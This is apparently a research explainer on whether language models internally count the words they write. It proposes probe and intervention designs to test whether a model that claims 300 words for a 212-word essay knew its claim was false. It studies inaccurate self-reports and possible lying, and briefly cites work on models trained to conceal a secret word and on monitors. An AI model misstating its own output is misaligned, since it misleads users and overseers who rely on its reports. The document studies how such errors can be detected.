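The weight λ starts at 0.01 and falls to zero along a cosine curve, so counting matters most at the beginning. The researchers trained four models on 8,732 requests for 10 to 4,000 words. The table shows how far each model's texts then deviated from the requested length on LIFEBench, for targets under 4,000 words:

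| Model | Original | Length training only | Length and counting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 31% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 17% | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 22% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 20% | 13% |

Adding the counting task helped all four models. They may have learned to represent length better and used this when writing, or the extra task may have improved training more generally. With length training alone, the model's outputs quickly became less varied and its progress levelled off, whereas the combined training kept the outputs more varied. Training models to answer a different question about their texts, such as what the topic was, could serve as a control to separate the two explanations.

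Training models only to count had almost no effect on how well they followed length requests. LIFEBench scores this from 0 to 100, and a 212-word text for a 300-word request gets 23. Counting training changed the average score from 40.9 to 40.7 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 46.0 to 46.8 for Qwen2.5-3B. Models trained on counting and then on length scored 3.93 points higher on average than models trained only on length, but lower than models trained on both tasks together.

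The researchers call this a gap between cognition and action. Since these scores measure compliance, not the accuracy of stated counts, the small effect of counting training could also mean that the models hadn't learned to count well. Either way, the later gains suggest that the models learned something from counting training that they used only once they were rewarded for the right length. A model in the 300/212 example could similarly have a usable estimate of 212 words without using it to decide when to stop.

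### Length at the first and last token

*LARFT* also tests whether the model's activations encode length. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B respond to 100 LIFEBench prompts with targets of 128 to 512 words, then trained linear probes to predict each response's actual word count. One set of probes used the activations at the first generated token, and the other used those at the last. The researchers did this for the original model, a version with length training only, and a version with both kinds of training.

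At the first token, the probes could barely predict length until around layer 10 of 28. At the last token, they could predict it from about layer 2 onward. At both tokens, their predictions correlated best with the true counts in the model that had learned both tasks.

The researchers interpret the first reading as a plan and the second as awareness of what the model has written. The reading at the first token has a simpler explanation, because the prompt contains the requested length. A probe that reads only this number will predict the true count well if the model complies, and better still after training has improved its compliance. (The remaining-length probes of Merzouk and colleagues mostly avoided this problem, since their natural-language tasks set no target length.)

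The same problem affects the last token, where the model can still attend to the request. But the difference between the layers suggests that the probe there detects something else. If the requested length takes about ten layers to become readable at the first token, it probably doesn't become readable within two layers at the last. A signal in layer 2 looks more like the record of generated tokens that Moon and colleagues found in the second layer's attention output.

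The accuracy of this record is less certain. Each probe was trained on only 80 responses, which mixed English words with Chinese characters. With lengths spread evenly from 128 to 512 words, a correlation of 0.9, for example, would leave a typical error of about 48 words. A probe with that accuracy could usually distinguish 212 words from 300, but not from 250.

To test whether a stated count draws on this record, researchers would have to vary the requested and true lengths independently and compare each with the decoded and stated counts.

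## How to compare an internal count with a stated count

If a model writes a 212-word essay and then states that it has 300 words, a program that counts words can show the error. Researchers can study the model's activations to find out whether a more accurate count was available when the model made the statement, and whether the statement depended on that count. To do this, they need a probe that reads only the number of words written, a comparison that allows for the probe's error, and experiments that change one possible source of the stated count at a time.

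A brief search found no published experiment that compares decoded and stated counts for claims about text length, so the design is partly a proposal. It uses controls from research on lists, images and videos.

### What else a count probe might read

In many counting prompts, the number of items, the number of tokens and the position of the last token rise together. In Ait Hou and colleagues' example lists of common words, each word is one token and the rest of the prompt stays the same, so each extra word adds one token and moves the last token one place further along. A probe trained on such lists could score well by using position instead of the count.

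The lists of random strings would break the link between item count and token position, because 11 strings take 49 tokens. A probe that reads the number of items should still give 11, while one that reads position should give a much larger number.

An essay has more confounds than a list because the instruction contains a number too. The table gives illustrative probe readings for four changes to the 300/212 example, assuming a perfectly accurate probe trained on texts with 1.32 tokens per word.

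| Change to the example | If the probe reads words written | If it reads something else |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens of filler before the instruction | 212 | 288 (token position) |
| Rarer words, so that 212 words take 318 tokens instead of 280 | 212 | 241 (tokens written) |
| The same text, but the instruction asks for 450 words | 212 | 450 (requested length) |
| The same instruction, but the text stops after 106 words | 106 | 300 (requested length) |

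Filler before the instruction doesn't change a token's distance from the start of the reply, so a probe could still read that distance instead of the count. Using words of varying token length helps separate the two. Too much filler can also disturb the counting. When Ait Hou and colleagues put about 760 tokens of filler before their prompts, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on lists of 5 items fell from 100% to 90%. They were testing the model's answers, but the same prompts could be used to test a probe.

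A probe may also read a mixture of two quantities. Suppose the activations carry the number of target items k and the total length of the list L in separate directions. If every item is a target, k and L are equal, so any weights that add up to 1 give the right answer:

ŷ = 0.5k + 0.5L = k

In a list of 30 items with only 10 targets, the same probe gives 20. This could explain a result from Dai and Fan, whose probes for uniform lists did not work on mixed ones. New probes trained on the mixed lists recovered the number of targets with an R² of 0.70 to 0.99. (Mixed lists are also harder for the models, so the count itself may be less accurate or take another form there.)

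Keeping the confound constant can create a new one, so it is safer to let the confound and the count vary independently. Khoshnoodi and Bargal made all their animations equally long, which made the count proportional to the speed of the flashes. Likewise, if every reply had exactly 280 tokens, the number of words would depend only on how many tokens each word takes. A probe could then read the typical length of a word and convert it to a word count.

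When researchers can't remove a confound, they can measure how much it explains. In the real videos, count and duration had a 0.62 correlation. A predictor that used only duration had an average error of 57% of the true count, compared with 30% for the probe on Cosmos-Reason2. For essays, the equivalent would be a predictor that uses only token position.

*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) takes a stricter approach, using separate probes for positions 32, 64 and 100 in a transformer that reads strings of symbols. Each probe was trained to predict how often a symbol has occurred so far. All the examples for a given probe have the same position, so position can't explain the differences between counts. A control probe that received only the current token's vector from before the first layer had an R² of practically zero at position 64. This design doesn't show whether a probe trained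 at one position works at others, as a probe for essays of different lengths would have to.

### Separating the true length from the requested length

When a model follows instructions, the true and requested lengths are nearly the same, so researchers have to create texts where they differ. Causal attention makes this easy. Merzouk and colleagues point out that running a finished text through the model again gives the same activations at each position as when the model first wrote it. Researchers can therefore store an essay, change one thing and run it again.

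Researchers could pair each essay with several instructions, asking for 150, 300 or 450 words, and pair each instruction with texts of many lengths. They could cut some texts short at the end of a sentence and add paragraphs to others. A cut text usually lacks a conclusion, so a probe might detect how finished the essay seems instead of how long it is. To control for this, they could include complete short essays that were written for a shorter target and then placed under the 300-word instruction.

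With the requested and true lengths varying independently, a regression shows what the decoded count D follows:

D = a + b₁L + b₂R + b₃P

L is the true count, R the requested length and P the token position. A clean probe has b₁ close to 1 and b₂ and b₃ close to 0. If b₁ were 0.6 and b₂ were 0.4, with a and b₃ at zero, the probe would read 247 in the example where R is 300 and L is 212. That reading looks like a poor count, but it is partly a copy of the requested length.

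The probe's training data should have the same crossed design, so that reading the instruction doesn't improve its predictions. All versions of one essay must go in either the training data or the test data, because otherwise the probe could recognise an essay it has already seen. Khoshnoodi and Bargal similarly kept all clips from one source video together.

This method is limited because some of these texts are unlike anything the model would write after that instruction. A 212-word reply to a 300-word request is realistic, since models often fall short by that much, but a 100-word reply to a 450-word request may not be. Researchers could check whether the probe's errors grow as the combinations of request and reply become less natural.

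### Checking the probe itself

Activation vectors have thousands of numbers, so a weighted sum can fit a few hundred counts perfectly even if it doesn't generalize. Dai and Fan's probes still had an R² of 0.94 to 0.999 in uniform lists on counts left out of training. But at most of the layers they probed, the noise was larger than half an item, so those probes could estimate a count but not reliably identify the exact number.

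A probe may also memorise its answers, and John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to test for this. In a control task, researchers give each word an arbitrary label, so that "bank" might always be 7 and "river" always 2. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which one goes with each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity may have memorised its answers to the real task as well.

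Datta and colleagues argue that their letter-counting probes don't need a control task, because no word or token in the training data appears in the test data. That rules out memorising the answer for each word, but not a confound such as word length, since longer words tend to contain more of any given letter.

For essays, a control task could assign each topic an arbitrary count, such as 340 for volcanoes and 120 for chess, and use it for every essay on that topic. If a probe trained on these counts predicts them for new essays on the same topics, it can identify topics, so researchers should test the probe for actual counts on topics left out of its training data.

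A simpler check is to shuffle the true counts among the training examples. Khoshnoodi and Bargal's shuffled probe was off by 6.57 repetitions on average, about as accurate as random guessing, since two numbers drawn at random from 1 to 20 differ by 6.65 on average. But as with the list probes, this check doesn't rule out a probe that reads token position.

The probe also needs training texts that cover the whole range of the comparison. Ait Hou and colleagues found that a probe trained on short lists can give nearly the same number for every longer list. In the 300/212 example, the training texts might run from 100 to 450 words. Researchers could leave texts of 190 to 230 words out of training, then check that the probe gives the right counts for them.

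Finally, researchers should report the probe's error separately for texts that miss their target. Suppose 80 of 100 replies miss by 10 words and the other 20 miss by 90 words. A probe that reads only the requested length has an average error of

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 26 words

The error is 90 words on the 20 replies that matter for false claims, which is worse than the overall figure suggests. The gap was smaller for the list probe that Ait Hou and colleagues trained on Qwen2.5-32B. That probe was right 95% of the time when the model's answer was right and 85% when the model's answer was wrong. This difference suggests that some lists were hard for both the probe and the model, and it means the probe's overall accuracy slightly overstates how well it works on the model's errors.

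### When to take the reading

Asking a model about its state can change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes for four emotional concepts, such as sad versus happy, in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each turn of a conversation, they asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9. They read the probes during the response that preceded the question and again at the start of the answer.

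The question shifted the readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same place in the next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous response shifted them by the same amount, although it didn't mention emotion. The model's ratings were more strongly associated with the reading taken after the question than with the one before it. Martorell and Bianchi warn that the later reading may partly reflect the number the model is about to give.

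A count probe could have the same problem. If it reads the activations just before "300" appears, it may pick up the coming answer, and the decoded and stated counts would then agree for that reason alone. It would be better to apply the probe at the last token of the essay, before the closing line begins. These probes measured emotions, so how far a question would shift a count is unknown.

Reading the model's internal state at the end of the essay can miss a count that the model computes only later, when the task requires it. In the fruit lists that Hasani and colleagues studied, the running tally was clear when the question came before the list and weak when it came after. Researchers should therefore also read the internal state where the model states its count, and treat a failure to find a count at the end of the essay as inconclusive.

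### Comparing the numbers

Suppose a probe has passed these checks and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 words. At the end of the 212-word essay, it estimates 220 words. These figures are illustrative, since no one has built such a probe.

The reading is 8 words from the true count and 80 from the stated count. A likelihood ratio expresses how much better one explains it than the other. It divides the probability of reading 220 if the activations carry a count of 212 by the probability of reading 220 if they carry a count of 300. With normal errors, this is

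LR = exp([(D − S)² − (D − L)²] / 2σ²)

D is the decoded count, S the stated count, L the true count and σ the probe's error. For the example, the ratio is

exp[(80² − 8²) / (2 × 20²)] = exp(7.92) ≈ 2,750

The reading is about 2,750 times more probable if the activations carry the true count. Now suppose the user had asked for 230 words, and the model wrote the same 212 words and claimed 230:

| | Claim of 300 words | Claim of 230 words |
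|---|---|---|
| True count | 212 | 212 |
| Decoded count | 220 | 220 |
| Distance from decoded to true count | 8 | 8 |
| Distance from decoded to stated count | 80 | 10 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2,750 | 1.05 |
| Chance that a reading falls nearer the stated count, if the activations carry the true one | 1.4% | 33% |

A ratio of 1.05 is no evidence either way. A program can show that the claim of 230 is false, but the probe can't show whether the activations represented a more accurate count. If the probe's error is 20 words, a reading exactly equal to the true count gives a ratio of 20 when the true and stated counts are about 49 words apart.

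The ratio of 2,750 is also too high. It depends on the far tail of the normal distribution, and real probes make large errors more often than that distribution predicts. If 2% of readings were arbitrary numbers between 0 and 500, the ratio would fall to about 390. That still strongly favours the true count, but the drop shows why researchers should measure the errors on held-out texts instead of assuming they are normally distributed.

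Taking several readings from one essay would help very little. Dai and Fan found that their probes' errors at neighbouring counts had correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. If ten readings have an error of 20 words each and a correlation of 0.95, their average still has an error of

20 × √[(1 + 9 × 0.95) / 10] ≈ 19.5 words

Separate essays help more. If the activations carry the true count and the gap is 18 words, as in the second case, about eight essays with independent errors would typically give a combined ratio of 20. This would support a conclusion about the model's general behaviour, but not about any single claim.

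### A probe can correct the model's own mistake

Researchers train the probe to give the true count, so it learns to correct any regular error in the model's own estimate. This weakens the comparison, however accurate the probe is.

The overestimating model from the previous section, whose internal estimate rises by 1.4 for every word, is an example. After 212 words its estimate is about 297, and it claims 300. If the activations carry this estimate along one direction, the probe simply learns to divide by 1.4:

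297 / 1.4 ≈ 212

The decoded count is correct and differs from the stated count by 88 words, yet the stated count matches the model's own estimate. The probe shows that the activations contain enough information to work out the true count, but not what number the model would compute from that information. To find that number, researchers have to test what the stated count depends on.

### Changing the internal count

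The most direct test is to change the count inside the model and see whether the stated count changes. Researchers could shift the internal count by the equivalent of 60 words at every word of the essay, from a middle layer onward. The stated count should then change if the model bases it on the internal count, and stay at 300 if the model copies it from the instruction.

When Dai and Fan shifted the internal count in lists, the answers of three models moved by 0.2 to 0.5 per unit. At the same rate, a shift of 60 words would change the stated count by 12 to 30 words. The experiment also needs random shifts of the same size as a control. At one layer of gpt-oss-20b, a random shift moved the answer by 0.20 per unit, compared with 0.34 for the count shift. Much of the apparent effect at that layer could therefore have come from disturbing the model.

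Changing the internal count might also affect the model without changing the number it states. Dai and Fan blended the last-layer activations from two lists in different proportions. The answer switched from one list's count to the other's at about the halfway point, and in four of the six models no number in between ever ranked first. A claim of 300 could likewise stay the same under a moderate shift in the internal count and then jump under a larger one.

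Researchers should record the probabilities of many possible claims, not only the one the model makes. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) supports this with results from another task, in which models had to report whether their activations had been altered. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer in every trial that could be scored, but its confidence was lower after real interventions than after sham ones, and distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.647 (chance is 0.5).

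*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* reports an intervention on counts in images. For each image, the experiment shifted InternVL2-1B's activations away from the probe's direction for the model's answer and towards the probe's direction for the correct answer. On one set of images, this raised accuracy from about 27% to 46%, while random directions gave no such gain, which shows that the probe's directions can influence the answer.

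But the experimenters used the correct answer to choose each push, and they tested only one model. For the essay, pushing the internal count towards a number that appears nowhere, such as 260, would be more informative. If the stated count moved to 260, neither the instruction nor the real length of the text could explain the change.

### Asking again without the target

A simpler test needs no access to the activations. Researchers can give the model its own text in a new prompt that omits the requested number and ask for the length again, as Xiao and colleagues did with summaries. The question should be neutral, such as "How many words does this text have?", with no example number and no mention of a target.

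Putting the text in a new prompt removes the target length, but it also changes everything else that came before the text. A closer comparison would keep the conversation and the essay the same, and replace only "300 words" in the request with "a short essay". Any change in the model's stated count must then come from the instruction. The reverse experiment keeps the essay and changes the request to 450 words. If the model then claims 450, it is repeating the requested number.

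These tests also distinguish the overestimating model from one that has an accurate estimate but repeats the requested length. Without a target length, the overestimating model should still give a count of about 300, because that is its internal estimate. The other model should give a count near 212, provided its estimate can affect its answer.

### Using a text by another author

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a way to test whether a model can report on its own text better than an outsider can. Four models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens, was high or low. The study compared these judgements with predictions that the same model and other models made from the prompt and the sentence.

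The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence. They seemed to infer the setting from the style of the text, as any reader could.

There is less reason to expect the model that wrote a text to be better than other models at estimating its length. A model's activations depend on the tokens, so the same 212 words after the same instruction give the same internal count whoever wrote them. If another model estimates the length just as well, the first model's estimate contains nothing a reader couldn't work out, but it may still come from a real count.

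The comparison is more useful for tracing how the request influences the stated count. Researchers could place 212 words by another author in the reply, after the 300-word instruction, and let the model write the closing line that gives the word count. If the stated count is 300, it can't depend on the model having written the text. If the count drops to about 212 when the same text appears without the instruction, the request is the likely source of the 300.

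The table shows what four explanations of the original claim predict. The figures assume ideal conditions, with a count shift that takes full effect.

| Explanation of the claim of 300 | Probe reading | Answer without the target | Claim if the request becomes 450 | Claim if the count shifts up by 60 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the request but has an accurate count | about 212 | about 212 | 450 | 300 |
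| Repeats the request and has no count | no better than the baselines | a guess | 450 | 300 |
| Reports an estimate that is 1.4 times too high | about 212 | about 300 | about 300 | about 380 |
| Favours 300 as a familiar number | about 212 or no better than the baselines | 300 | 300 | 300 |

No single column separates all four. For example, the probe reading can be the same for a model that repeats the request and one that overestimates. Real models may also combine these sources, and their claims would then fall between the predictions.

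### A detector built from two probes

The closest work is *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, which tested four vision-language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on counting 1 to 9 objects in an image. For each model, one probe learned to predict the true count from the activations at the last text token, and another learned to predict the number the model would give. Two of the study's four error detectors compare the predictions of such a pair of probes and flag an error when they differ. The other two learn more directly to predict whether the answer will be wrong.

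The detectors for the two InternVL2 models had nearly perfect F1 scores. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, and it depends heavily on how often the model errs. InternVL2-1B was wrong on about 74% of the artificial images, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.85. On one set of images, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong only 8% of the time, and flagging everything would give an F1 of about 0.14. The lower scores for the Qwen models therefore don't necessarily mean that their activations contain less information about errors.

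The study then used the detectors to correct answers. When a detector flagged an answer, the model received a second prompt saying that the answer was definitely wrong and asking for the correct count. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four detectors. In the random condition, the same number of images got a second prompt, but they were chosen without regard to the detector.

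| Model and images | No second prompt | Second prompt for all | For a random selection | For flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B, mixed colours and shapes | 26.5 | 23.5 | 24.0 | 31.8 |
| InternVL2-4B, mixed colours and shapes | 34.6 | 50.9 | 45.7 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, mixed colours and shapes | 71.5 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, CountBench (real images) | 79.9 | 89.0 | 81.1 | 88.6 |

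InternVL2-4B had the largest gain in the study, 15.6 points, but most of it came from asking again, since random selection gained 11.1 points. The detector's contribution is clearer for Qwen3-VL-8B, which gained 8.7 points with the detector and 1.2 with random selection.

The same method could work for essays, with one probe for the true word count and one for the count the model will output. If each probe had an independent error of 20 words, their difference would have an error of √(20² + 20²), or about 28 words. A detector with a threshold of twice that error, about 57 words, would usually flag a stated count of 300 for a 212-word text but miss most stated counts of 230. However, both probes read the same activations, so their errors probably wouldn't be independent.

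The second probe is useful mainly as a warning before the model states a length, because afterwards researchers can read the claim itself. Essays also add a confound, because their prompts contain a target number and the object-counting prompts do not. A probe for the claimed length could do well just by detecting the "300" in the instruction. A difference between the two probes' outputs would then show that the essay missed its target, regardless of what the model was about to claim. Researchers would have to train the second probe on texts where the claimed length differs from the requested one.

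### Tools that turn activations into text

A probe measures only what researchers trained it to measure. Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language, so without training a count probe, a researcher could in principle ask how many words the model has written.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes the two parts of a natural language autoencoder. A verbaliser turns an activation vector into a description, and a reconstructor turns the description back into a vector. Training them together favours descriptions that preserve the information needed to reconstruct the vector. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them.

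Training an autoencoder does not guarantee that the description will include a count. If the word count makes up only a small part of the vector, leaving it out hardly affects the reconstruction. A description such as "an essay about volcanoes, close to its end" might be enough to reconstruct the vector well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the related criticism that a description can be good enough to pick out an activation without explaining what the activation does in the model.

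Evidence on reliability is mixed. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They had an autoencoder describe the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, which revealed the word for most of the models. A similar comparison could use 212-word and 300-word versions of the same essay, though a number may be harder to recover than a word the model was trained to hide.

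Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), however, report in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* that existing tools of both kinds can give incomplete or invented descriptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that monitors were somewhat worse at picking out the true account of what a model was doing when given an activation oracle's answer than when given an autoencoder's explanation of the same activation. The two texts shared only a minority of their concepts. The study also found that some explanations drew on the verbaliser's own processing instead of the monitored model's.

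That last problem is serious for counts because the verbaliser is itself a language model. If it detects that an essay is about to end, it may output a typical length learned in training, such as 300 or 500 words, and this guess would look like a reading of the activations.

Zhao and colleagues propose a more transparent method, in which a tool reconstructs the source text from an activation and a separate model answers questions about the reconstruction. This improved the recovery of details by up to 9.3 percentage points over the best earlier method. For length, however, the separate model would be counting the words in the reconstruction, so even a correct answer would show how much of the essay the tool had recovered, not that the original model had counted it.

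Researchers can judge any of these tools by the same standard as a probe. They can give it activations from texts whose true and requested lengths vary independently, compare its answers with the program's counts, and measure its typical error. They should also have a language model guess the length of each text from a short summary. Unless the tool is clearly more accurate than those guesses, its answer of "about 210 words" is not evidence of an internal count.

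## Whether a readable count shows that the model knew

Suppose researchers run the tests from the previous section on the 300/212 example and find a reliable count of about 212 words in the activations, just before the model claims 300. It is tempting to conclude that the model knew its claim was false. That conclusion depends on four conditions:

1. The count is present, so a researcher can work it out from the activations.
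2. The model uses the count for something, such as deciding when to begin the last paragraph.
3. The count is available to the computation that produces the closing claim.
4. The model makes the claim despite the count. The count favours 212, and something else outweighs it.

A successful probe shows only that the count is present. Zuo and colleagues found readable information about position even in untrained models, which have random weights and have not learned to use it. Claude 3.5 Haiku does use its character count to break lines, but nobody has shown that this count is available when the model states a length.

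Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of availability. When researchers asked Haiku for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, its activations represented Texas, and it answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which shows that the model used the intermediate step to produce its answer. No comparable result exists for a model's claim about the length of its essay.

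### The case for saying that the model knows

Some researchers do describe the count as knowledge. Garcia writes that "the model knows the count but the output pathway is geometrically misaligned". On this view, the error arises only when the model converts the count into output. Similarly, someone who says "Tuesday" by a slip of the tongue may still know that it is Wednesday.

One of Garcia's experiments supports this view. He used the probe's reading to correct the scores of the digit tokens at each step as Qwen3-8B wrote its answer. This raised the share of correct counts from 7.2% to 72.4%. The model represented a correct number internally but lacked a connection from it to the output.

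But the connection in this experiment depended on a probe that Garcia had trained on correct answers. A person who says "Tuesday" when they mean Wednesday can correct themselves without such help, and they still turn up to their Wednesday appointment. A comparable test for a model is whether it uses the accurate count in anything else it does. Ait Hou and colleagues told Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2 27B to output the number of arguments they would pass to a software tool, using the same lists of words as before. Both models still gave nearby even numbers when the correct number was odd, so the readable count did not help with this more practical task either.

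Ait Hou and colleagues conclude that "knows but won't say" best describes the models in which the true count was much easier to read from the activations than the wrong answer. When a model answered incorrectly, their probe for the model's own answer was right 40% to 67% of the time in the Qwen models and Gemma, but 73% of the time in OLMo and 76% in Llama.

### Why presence is weak evidence

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) explains why decoding information from a model's activations can't, by itself, show that the model uses that information. Researchers train the model for one task and the probe for another, so the probe's score depends only on the activations it receives, not on what the model then predicts.

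Belinkov describes training a probe as a way to estimate mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. This helps explain why presence alone means so little. Let C be the word count, X the complete text and h the activations that the model computes from it. Computation can't add information about C that X didn't contain, so

I(C; h) ≤ I(C; X)

A text always contains at least as much information about its length as the model's activations do. Anyone can count the 212 words on a printed page, but that doesn't mean the page knows its length. Activations support the claim that the model knew the length only if they hold the count in a form that the rest of the model can easily use, and the model does use it.

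A probe can also read a property from a model whose task doesn't require it. Belinkov discusses an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property could not help with the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it. Length could be similar, since it changes with every token a model reads and may leave traces in the activations even if the model doesn't use them.

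If a probe can read a count from a model, that is still some evidence that the model uses the count. Belinkov cites a study in which models' predictions were more consistent with a property when a probe could extract it more easily. But this is a tendency across properties, and the counting studies include clear exceptions. For example, the edits by Dai and Fan changed the probe's reading but not the model's answer.

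Merzouk and colleagues leave open whether the model uses the information about remaining length that the probe reads. They write that researchers would have to patch or remove the activity that occurs naturally along the probe's direction to find out.

### When activations represent a count

Philosophers have proposed stricter standards than readability. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property, so that later layers treat the input as if it had a value it doesn't have.

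The criterion of misrepresentation matters because it lets a representation explain errors as well as successes. In Harding's example, a model wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, correcting this representation should correct the judgement.

The table applies the three criteria to counts from earlier sections.

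| Count | Information | Use | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters in a line (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Yes | Yes, a false count changes where the line breaks | Yes, the string "@@" makes the count restart |
| Items in a list (gpt-oss-20b) | Yes | Partly, shifting the count moves the answer | Yes, after the researchers put in another list's count, the model usually continued from it |
| Words in an essay | Some, from probes on 100 replies | Untested | Untested |

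By these criteria, Haiku represents the number of characters in a line, and the restart at "@@" is the kind of error Harding has in mind.

Harding's criteria are relative to a task, however. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that a representation should help explain a system's behaviour across a range of tasks to which the property is relevant. Haiku's count partly meets this stricter standard, because "@@" also disturbed the model's answers when researchers asked it to compare the lengths of two texts. On this view, showing that a model uses a word count for one purpose, such as deciding when to stop writing, would not settle whether the count plays any part in its closing claim of "300 words".

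A component of a model could also represent the count without the model as a whole knowing it. The human visual system, for example, represents the slightly different images in the two eyes, but people generally can't say what the differences are. Harding limits her account to what she calls subpersonal representations, which belong to components of a system, so it covers the claim that layer 12 represents the count but not the claim that the model knew it.

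### From a count to a belief about the claim

A model with a count of 212 would also have to compare it with 300 to believe that "300 words" is false. Models sometimes do this, as when Haiku checks the length of the current line against the allowed width, but a model may not compare its count with the number it is about to state.

Anthropic's study includes an example of a model holding all the parts of an answer without putting them together. Researchers asked Haiku to take the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make the result. The model wrote "BOMB" and began to give instructions before it refused. Separate parts of the network had each contributed letters, and the researchers found no sign that the model had combined them into the idea of a bomb beforehand. A probe trained on the letters might well have read "bomb" from the activations, but that would not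 have shown that the model recognised the request as dangerous at that point.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for when a model's internal representation counts as something like a belief. Such a representation would label a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and the model would use that label to produce its output. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

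Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right on questions where the model should be right. Probes for short lists meet this standard well. But accuracy alone can't show that a probe has found a belief, because other properties often coincide with the one researchers want. Herrmann and Levinstein tested earlier probes that were more than 80% accurate at telling true statements from false ones. When they added sentences with "not", such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%. The probes had apparently learned something that matched truth only in the original sentences. A count probe that tracks token position would fail in a similar way.

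The readings of a coherent count would obey simple arithmetic. If the first paragraph has 80 words and the second has 132, the readings at their ends should be 80 and 212. After both paragraphs, the model should also treat "fewer than 250 words" as true and "at least 250 words" as false. The running tallies that Hasani and colleagues found are not fully coherent, since a count of apples could restart after a run of oranges.

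Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. The best evidence on this is how unevenly the probes for remaining length transfer between datasets. Across the three models that Merzouk and colleagues studied, probes trained on natural-language tasks beat the median on 29 of 44 combinations with other datasets, but probes trained on counting tasks did so on only 2 of 28.

The last criterion, use, is the most relevant to a false claim. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs are useful to a system whether it aims to deceive or to tell the truth. A model could therefore use an accurate count and still report a different number, so a false claim doesn't show that the belief was missing. Researchers testing for use also have to look at behaviour other than the reported number, such as whether changing the internal count makes the model add another paragraph.

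Their accuracy criterion conflicts somewhat with *Representation in large language models*, which observes that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success within one kind of task. An estimate that is always 40% too high could work well enough for deciding when to end an essay, if the model had learned to stop at the right reading. Such an estimate would represent length but give the model no reason to doubt the claim of 300 words.

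### What a model can report about itself

Asking the model may not show whether it knew, because models learn to describe their own processing separately from learning to do it. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the approximate size of the sum while another works out its last digit. But when asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, which adds 6 and 9 and carries the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. Similarly, if a model says that it counted the words of its essay, it may be repeating what people usually say.

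Researchers have since tested whether models can report on their internal states at all. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for introspection:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would lead to a different report.
- This influence is internal and doesn't pass through text the model has already written.
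- The model has an internal representation of being in that state, and doesn't simply turn the state into words.

Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the strongest models in the study, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed, and that even correct reports often included other details the model may have made up.

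By these criteria, a claim about length is not introspection, even when it is correct, because the model can count the text as anyone else could, without consulting any private state. *Latent Introspection* (2026) similarly requires that outsiders lack access to what the model reports. A model could therefore know that its essay has 212 words without being able to introspect. The claim "I knew it was too short when I wrote 300" instead describes an earlier internal state, and current evidence gives little reason to rely on that claim.

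The same applies to a denial, because an honest speaker can be wrong about what they knew. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* cites research in which people gave plausible but invented accounts of their own mental processes, and failed to notice when someone had swapped the outcome of a choice they had made.

The introspection studies are more useful as a guide to mechanisms. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten marked positions, or at none, and asked the model which position it was. Three open models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. (The researchers had selected the concepts that each model could locate best.)

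In the middle of the network, 32 attention heads called "gate heads" influenced whether the model reported a change at all. One or two "router heads" in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even though the router heads still supplied the location.

This is a clear case of information in a working part of the network that doesn't affect the answer. A similar gate could control whether a model's word count affects its answer. If researchers found the components that act as this gate, they could switch them on and see whether the claimed count changed from 300 to 212.

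Such an experiment would have to rule out what *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) calls causal bypassing, in which an intervention produces an accurate report by a route that doesn't pass through the internal state in question. For example, raising the internal word count might make the essay seem closer to its end, and the model might then state a larger number because complete essays tend to be longer, not because it read the count.

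### How researchers separate lying from error

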